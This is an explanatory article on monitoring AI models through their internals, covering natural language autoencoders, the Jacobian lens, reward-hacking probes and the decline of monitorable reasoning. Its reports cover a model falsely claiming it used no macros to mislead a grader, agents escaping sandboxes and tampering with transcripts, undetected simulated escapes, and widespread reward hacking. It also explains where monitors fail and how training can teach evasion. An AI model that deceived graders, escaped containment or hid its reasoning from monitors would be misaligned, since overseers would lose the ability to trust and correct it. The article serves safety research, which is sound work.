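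The model's belief can't be observed, so the researchers could only check such a result indirectly, by changing things that ought to raise or lower that belief. They steered the model towards and away from test awareness on six evaluations, and the NLA measure rose and fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but a result of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test a fifth of the time.

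The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a case closer to misconduct. During training, the model was supposed to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The NLA's output indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's text, so a monitor that read only that text would have had no evidence except the contradiction in the code.

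### False details, and the choice of layer

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An investigator can use these patterns as rules of thumb and check details against the text, but can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could study errors only in claims that can be checked against the text.

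An error rate that an investigator can tolerate may be too high for an automatic monitor. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned deception and the monitor read 50 tokens per transcript, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, of innocent transcripts. Requiring the same claim at several tokens would reduce these false alarms, but it would also miss thoughts that last only a moment. Reading only a sample of tokens can miss them too. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own text, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model wrote about it.

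Reading more tokens with an NLA takes a lot of compute, because each description can run to nearly 500 tokens and comes from a model as large as the target. Translating 50 activations can mean generating almost 25,000 tokens, several times the length of the answer being examined. A linear probe takes almost no compute by comparison, so an NLA is better suited to samples, or to the later stages of a cascade, than to reading all traffic.

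The choice of layer also matters. The researchers also tested a small Claude model that others had trained with a hidden goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. It had learned reward models' supposed preferences from an invented Oxford study, so it added chocolate to recipes, for instance. Auditing agents with an NLA could work out the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. But when the NLA was trained on a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, its explanations described individual habits and never mentioned reward models. A monitor attached to that layer would have missed the motive. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

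### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes less compute and gives single words instead of paragraphs. Anthropic introduced it in the same work as the "J-space" described earlier. It shows which words an activation tends to push the model towards. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising the third number of an activation by 0.1 raises the fifth number of the model's final list of numbers by 0.2, the corresponding entry is 2. The researchers average this table over many tokens to get one fixed table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and convert the result into scores for words, much as the model does after its last layer.

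*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* explains why this interests auditors. The lens is based on the view that a model reasons deliberately in a small set of representations that it could put into words, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere. If so, a hidden objective or a suspicion that it is being tested would show up in those representations before it reached the output. The lens is of little use against misbehaviour that comes from the automatic processing.

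An average over many tokens also includes noisy ones. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The result is still one table per layer, so it takes no more computation to use. They present the work as preliminary, comparable to a short talk at a lab meeting.

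### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Developers would have little reason to put up with tools like these if reading the written reasoning were enough, and so far it has worked well. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had this monitor but wasn't running it on those agents.

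The incident is therefore stronger evidence for switching monitors on than for having them read the model's internals. It also showed that text records can be vulnerable to tampering. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated. Nobody could question the model afterwards, because it was no longer available. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals.

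The larger worry is that models will leave monitors less to read. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening in the frontier models it tests. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

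One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. When a model does a task this way, it leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

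When the institute told models to leave certain content out of the reasoning they do write, recent models also managed it more often than earlier ones, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

In another experiment, the institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring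 still works best where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, and the institute sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

The developers' findings agree with the institute's. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI also noticed that agents write much less reasoning once they know they are being monitored.

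A model that writes less still computes activations, so a probe has just as much data to work from, though it may not be able to interpret that data. If its training examples all came from models that spelled out their plans, the probe may have learned to recognise the written plan, and its score could fall when a model writes less. Developers would have to test their probes on problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning, as the NLA researchers did when they looked at transcripts with no written mention of a test.

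### The monitors in service

Anthropic had its own reasons to watch its models more closely. At the end of July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards had gained access to real computer systems because the test environment was misconfigured. A few days later the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic blamed security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both faults concern why a model acts as it does, and a filter for dangerous requests isn't designed to detect either.

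By October OpenAI was using probes for this purpose. OpenAI says its internal system is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents early enough for people to intervene. According to a forum post, *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes inspect activations at every token a model writes and flag worrying cases for closer investigation. They form the first layer of the system outlined at the start. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has red-teamers try to evade the system.

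The layers are necessary because there are so many transcripts. One recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million. Even at 2,000 tokens each, that is nearly a trillion tokens. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 481,000 harmless transcripts, far more than people can read, so a further automatic check has to come before human review.

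Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors for the same purpose. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. The team is focusing on misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on the root causes of unwanted behaviour, so a monitor's flag could start an investigation as well as serve as a warning. Recent investigations of misbehaviour have often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

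False details are so common in NLA descriptions that a monitor built on them alone would make a poor main defence. A weak monitor can still be useful behind a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. If text monitors miss 20 of every 100 bad actions and an internal monitor catches 30 per cent of those, the number missed falls to 14. The gain disappears if the developer trusts the internal monitor enough to relax the text monitors.

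Anthropic's change in priorities goes beyond monitors. For years its interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now favours research that can affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams now judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical problem. This brings the methods closer to products, but also means they can be compared with methods that need fewer resources.

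The main objection, which the forum post on OpenAI's probes takes from an older critique of the field, is that showing something inside a model is interpretable doesn't show that reading it improves safety more than a simpler check on behaviour would. For misuse, Google and Anthropic answered this with measured error rates and costs. A comparable answer for a model's hidden motives would need real cases in which text monitors failed and internal ones succeeded. The Mythos Preview script is one such case, but a monitor has to find these cases when nobody knows in advance where to look.

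### Probes for reward hacking

The comparison is easier to make with reward hacking, because it is common and leaves traces that people can check. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported on three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three common agent benchmarks, the models hacked in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

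These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include models that recognised an evaluation and reasoned about its hidden tests, or copied a solution from memory when told to work it out. A user who only wants correct code might not object to the copying. The figures show that an agent's score on such a benchmark can be a poor measure of what it can do honestly, but they don't mean that half of its everyday work is fraudulent.

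To find an internal signal, Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples, as in the first section. It then searched internet text for passages furthest along this direction. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it needed in an almost invisible pattern. Neither passage looks like the training examples, so the direction seems to track a general idea of gaming a measure. However, passages at the extreme end are weaker evidence of what a moderate score means, and a monitor has to deal mostly with moderate scores.

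Probes based on this work generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models missed when reading the chain of thought. This is a good case for using both kinds of monitor, but by itself it doesn't show that probes catch more hacks overall, since a language model may also catch some that the probe misses. When the two disagree, someone has to decide which is right. That is easy if the agent copied a file with the answers, but much harder if the only sign of a hack is in the activations.

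The high hack rates also make detection look easier than it would be where hacks are rare. There, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier example of misuse probes. A probe that works well on training runs and benchmarks may therefore need a second check to be useful on ordinary traffic.

Goodfire sells interpretability software, Silico, so it has an interest in the conclusion that every training run could have such a monitor. Its main claim is testable, because anyone can download the three models. The benefits it expects from acting on the flags are less certain, because it was still studying how much this would reduce reward hacking when it published the probes.

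### From a flag to a change in training

In November 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with Goodfire on monitoring and debugging training runs. There were also reports of acquisition talks. Debugging goes further than monitoring because its purpose is to find faults and change the run to fix them.

Goodfire suggests two responses to a flag. Engineers can pause a run to stop a hack in progress, or they can find environments that reward hacking and tasks that can't be solved honestly, and fix them before training continues. The second response lets the model's internals shape its training, but only through a person's decision about a task, and the probe's score never enters the reward.

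Under a reward penalty, cheating that the probe misses still earns full reward. But if the probe's flags lead an engineer to find and lock a test file that the model can overwrite, trying to overwrite it earns nothing, whether or not the probe would have detected the attempt. The repair therefore avoids giving the model an incentive to disguise this hack, which a penalty would do.

Goodfire's other response can turn monitoring into training without anyone intending it. If a probe stops a single attempt partway through, the training program has to either score the attempt or drop it. If it records a failure, the probe has in effect set the reward to zero, and the model is learning from the probe's score. If it drops the attempt, the probe is selecting the training data. To keep the probe as a pure monitor, the developer would have to stop the whole run for inspection, or let the attempt finish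 and count it as usual.

Repairing the environments that a probe flags also leaves some selection for hacks the probe misses. Suppose that 100 environments in a run can be hacked, and engineers use the probe to find and repair 90 of them. The model goes on learning from the other 10, where its hacks don't set off the probe. It now hacks much less, but a lack of alerts has become weaker evidence of good behaviour, because most of the remaining hacks are of a kind the probe can't detect. After many rounds of repair with the same probe, engineers need a detector that wasn't used in the repairs to estimate how much hacking is left.

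## What decides whether steering or training comes second

No frontier developer is known to steer its models or train them on internal signals as routinely as it now monitors them. Anthropic's run-time safeguard for Fable 5, which may have used steering vectors, lasted only days. Whether steering or training comes next depends partly on which version of each a developer would choose, because some versions are much easier to adopt than others. The table compares the most practical versions: capping one direction while the model runs, using a probe to select training data, and including a probe's score in the reward.

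| | Run-time cap | Data repair | Probe in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Tiny, but on every token served | One pass over the training data | Up to one extra pass over each answer |
| Systems to change | Serving software | Data preparation | RL software |
| Worst failure | Worse answers for every user | Useful lessons lost, some faults left in | A model that misbehaves undetected |
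| Undoing it | Switch it off | Train again on the original data | Return to an earlier version |
| Main rival | System prompt | Language model that reads the data | Language model that grades answers |
| Likely sponsor | Safeguards or product team | Post-training team | Post-training team |

Compute is unlikely to decide whether steering or training comes second. As a rough rule, a model uses two operations per weight to read or write a token, and training on that token uses six more. Writing an answer and training on it therefore takes about eight operations per weight for each token. Running the finished answer through the model again so that a probe can read the activations adds two, or 25%. A run with a KL penalty can avoid this extra pass, because a frozen copy of the starting model already processes every answer to compute the penalty. Putting the probe on that copy, as in *Features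 as Rewards*, would add almost no compute.

Which systems have to change matters more. Training produces an ordinary set of weights, so engineers can serve the model as before, and the usual pre-release tests cover the change. Steering alters the software that handles every user's requests, and it could also complicate a security measure. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its safety commitments, describes a prototype the company built because attackers might modify a model after training. The prototype checks whether outputs on production traffic come from a specific set of weights. Because steering changes the outputs but not the weights, such a check would raise false alarms unless it reproduced the steering exactly.

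Mistakes in steering are easier to notice and undo than mistakes in training. A badly chosen cap makes answers worse in ways users can see, and engineers can switch it off the same day. If training on a probe teaches a model to evade that probe, the developer may not notice. A developer that does notice can return to an earlier version, but by then it may have used the faulty model to write training data for the next one.

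Someone inside the company also has to want the change. Safeguards teams wanted probes because they were already paying for more expensive monitors. Steering's supporters have been auditors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a case where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. But auditors don't need steering in the product. A product team that wants an assistant that flatters users less can edit the system prompt today and ask for a change in training later. Post-training teams, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, are always looking for new kinds of feedback, and probes can provide one.

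### A massive pain or a few days' work

People disagreed in the comments on Nanda's February 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, about how hard it would be to use that feedback. Nanda wrote that frontier developers train on highly optimised software, and that changing it to use internals would be "a massive pain". He would be "very surprised" to see it happen soon, and expected it only if the gains were large and there was serious political will.

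A commenter didn't see why using a probe in training would be difficult, since the developer could run the model on an answer, apply the probe and add its output to the reward. Nanda partly conceded the point, saying this version would be "only fairly annoying". The developer could apply the probe while the model writes, which requires getting activations out of the software that generates answers, or run each finished answer through the model again, which is simpler but adds overhead. He still expected engineers to resist, and thought they had good reason to refuse extra complexity without a significant gain, because training is delicate and a failure is very expensive. Retraining the probe during the run would be "very annoying", he said, because it puts an unusual operation in the middle of training.

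One participant replied that the change would take "at most a few days" to write. They said a probe uses so little memory and compute that it should hardly interfere with anything else, and that even regular retraining was "not really that bad". Another thought developers already include every kind of task they can find in post-training, so one more source of reward wouldn't disrupt it.

The estimates are compatible if the few days are for writing the code and the pain is in getting it accepted into a very expensive training run. The coding has probably become easier since February, because Google and Anthropic have put probes on users' traffic, OpenAI has put them on its internal agents, and the software that generates answers during RL works much like the software that serves them. A developer may also be able to skip the retraining, which made little difference to honesty in *The Obfuscation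 Atlas*. But Anthropic's accidental training on the chain of thought showed that Nanda was right to worry about complexity.

The concession also applies only to using a probe in the reward. Sending gradients through a probe, or editing activations during training, requires changing the gradient computation, and nobody in the thread showed that this would be easy at frontier scale.

### How earlier predictions fared

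Nanda's forecast has held for ten months, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. That is limited evidence, because developers rarely publish everything that goes into their rewards and, like Anthropic, may not know it all themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the most ambitious target in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to be a tool that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that means the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss it. Anthropic's three measures of whether Mythos 5 recognised a test agreed only weakly, and natural language autoencoders still invent details. Amodei separately bet that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

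He was closer on how developers would use the tools. He expected examinations of a model's internals to become a key part of testing the most capable models before release, and compared them to the scans a doctor uses to guide a drug prescription and repeats afterwards. Anthropic has so far followed this pattern, using internals to diagnose a fault and ordinary training to correct it.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the more modest goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had moderate confidence in this part of the goal and high confidence in the rest, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed. In a 19 October update in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company reported that all recent system cards included evidence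 from interpretability. It didn't say directly whether that evidence had gone beyond behavioural methods, but the signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested even when it didn't write this down suggest that some of it had.

In the same update, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals were most effective. None of its current goals is about interpretability. The closest is to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development by January 2027, using central records and AI to analyse them. The roadmap therefore does not commit Anthropic to steering or to training on internals.

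In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn to practical uses in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, choosing a method but giving no timeline. Two team members, János Kramár and Josh Engels, led the Gemini probe paper published a month later. That work must have been well under way by December, so it is more an example of the new approach than a test of it. Still, the choice has held up well, since most of the tools that use a model's internals and are known to run on users' traffic are simple probes.

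### Goodfire's case for designing models

If training on internals comes second, Goodfire stands to gain the most. When it raised money in February 2026, it offered customers scientific discovery and "intentional design", which it illustrated with interpretable training pipelines and monitors for running models.

The argument for intentional design borrows from control engineering. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or the reward and train again. Goodfire calls this open-loop control, because nobody can see what the model is learning until it has learned it. The company wants to close the loop by examining the lesson in each example before the weights change. In the pirate example from earlier, it does this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For feature i, it calculates

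aᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ fᵢ(xₜ)(dᵢ·gₜ),

where n is the number of tokens, fᵢ(xₜ) is the feature's activity at token t, dᵢ is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Suppose the pirate feature has activities of 4 and 2 on two tokens, and dᵢ·gₜ is −0.5 on both. Then aᵢ is the average of −2 and −1, or −1.5. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative value means that the example would strengthen the pirate voice.

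If features are labelled in plain language, a developer can use a complaint such as "stop talking like a pirate" to select what the model should not learn from its training data. The complaint carries far more information than a single reward, and the developer doesn't have to collect new examples. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the voice another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms can keep the model from learning it, and names preventative steering and concept ablation among its inspirations. Any such algorithm has to intervene in the learning step, which is the hardest part of a frontier developer's software to add anything to.

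Goodfire sells its tools through Silico, which it calls "the first platform for intentional model design" in *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. Silico costs companies $1,000 a month per user, while projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Balsam is fairly optimistic about monitoring, but thinks developers will have to control what models learn. He also thinks some training techniques are risky enough to avoid.

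Goodfire markets its interventions partly on cost. *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises them as about 90 times cheaper than using a language model as judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The ratio matches the reward costs in *Features as Rewards*. If the advertised figures come from that work, the claim of no loss is slightly overstated, because accuracy on MMLU fell a little.

Nanda doubted that frontier developers would buy this. In his comments, he said the two hard parts were making a method work on a developer's systems and finding the exact recipe for its model, and Goodfire could do neither from outside. A developer might pay once for the idea, but would then learn enough to continue alone. He didn't expect any developer to pay more than about $25 million for work it could rediscover, and there were only about five possible customers. In Goodfire's place, he would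 sell to companies that fine-tune open models, because there are more of them and they have less expertise. A commenter replied that investors must expect more than $1.2 billion in profits, and that it was hard to see a source for these other than frontier training.

Recent events weaken the objection but don't refute it. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand security breaches its agents had caused. The price of $5 billion or more is at least 200 times Nanda's ceiling, but it would have bought a whole company and its staff, while Nanda was pricing one line of research. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

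Under the agreement announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Goodfire's researchers will instead work inside OpenAI, which gives them the access to its systems that Nanda thought an outsider would lack. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main users of their findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI could also learn the methods and then continue without Goodfire, much as Nanda predicted. Training on internals could therefore reach frontier models whether or not Goodfire's business succeeds.

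### A cap that rarely acts

Steering is most likely to come second if a fault appears after release, must be fixed before the next model and persists despite changes to the system prompt. A good candidate is the assistant's drift away from its usual manner in long conversations, because thousands of words may separate the system prompt from the point where the model goes wrong.

A developer could introduce an activation cap almost as cautiously as a probe, because computing the score that triggers the cap is itself a form of monitoring. Engineers could log that score in a shadow run, see which conversations would trigger the cap, and choose a threshold before letting the cap change the model's activations. They could then turn it on for a small share of users, compare the results, and remove it once retraining makes it unnecessary.

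The cap would have to act much less often than the one Lu and colleagues tested. Their threshold was the 25th percentile of recorded scores, so on similar text their cap would alter about a quarter of the activations at each capped layer. Even a cap that acted on only 1 per cent of tokens would alter about 99 per cent of 500-token answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) if triggers were independent. To leave 99.5 per cent of those answers unchanged, it could act on only about one token in 100,000. Drift probably clusters in a few conversations, which makes that target easier to reach. But a cap that acts so rarely may prevent less harm, so a developer would have to measure its benefit again at the new threshold.

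Outsiders would probably learn of such a cap from a system card that gives test results with and without it. Earlier signs would be a developer's paper that tests capping on its own production model with real traffic, or a promise to customers that a model runs as trained, with listed exceptions. After the reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, a developer has good reason to disclose a cap, and a cap that keeps the assistant in character would be much easier to defend in public than one that makes it less capable.

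### Repaired data, or a probe in the reward

Data repair needs no change to the software that trains or serves a model. As Ai2 explains, it does require the training data and recipe as well as the finished model. Outsiders have these only for fully open models such as Olmo, but a frontier developer has them for every model it trains. A post-training team could score its next data set with a probe, inspect the worst examples and drop them without another team's permission.

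The main obstacle to using interpretability in training is that language models can already read the data. According to Anthropic's archive of goals, the company reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, and found nothing that its existing checks had missed. It stopped the routine reviews, and a later repeat also found nothing. But reading the data may not be enough, because such a review finds only what its designers thought to look for. A harmless English question with a harmless Russian answer doesn't conflict with the constitution, yet pairs like that apparently taught Opus 4.6 to answer in the wrong language. The best argument for adding a probe is that comparing the activations on preferred and rejected answers can reveal a lesson that nobody thought to look for.

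Lindsey wants Anthropic's interpretability team to help the company anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which also suggests that training could come second. The change from diagnosis to training on internals could then be as small as letting a program, instead of an engineer, decide which training examples to drop.

A developer needs a stronger reason to put a probe in the reward, namely a fault that graders can't see in the text. Suppose a model gives the same correct date in two answers, once from knowledge and once as a lucky guess. A grader that checks the date rewards both, so the model learns that guessing is rewarded. With a probe for uncertainty, training could reward the model for admitting the guess. Hallucination also suits a cautious developer, who can check the finished model's claims against outside sources without having to detect its internal state. The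 developer has no such independent check for the model's motives.

Reward hacking is the fault developers are most likely to address next with interpretability, especially if models write down less of their reasoning. If the optimists in Nanda's thread are right, a developer that already runs probes on its training runs could connect them to the reward with only a few more days of coding. Developers will be most tempted to do this where the probes catch hacks that graders miss, but they will also have the fewest other ways to check the result there.

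The clearest sign of either kind of training would be a published rule on which detectors may influence training and which the developer holds back for testing. Outside assessors may also provide evidence. OpenAI has let in four groups of them, including Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo is placing six people in the company for four months, with access to selected training data and to records of interventions during training, and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, which might include the contents of a reward, but Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
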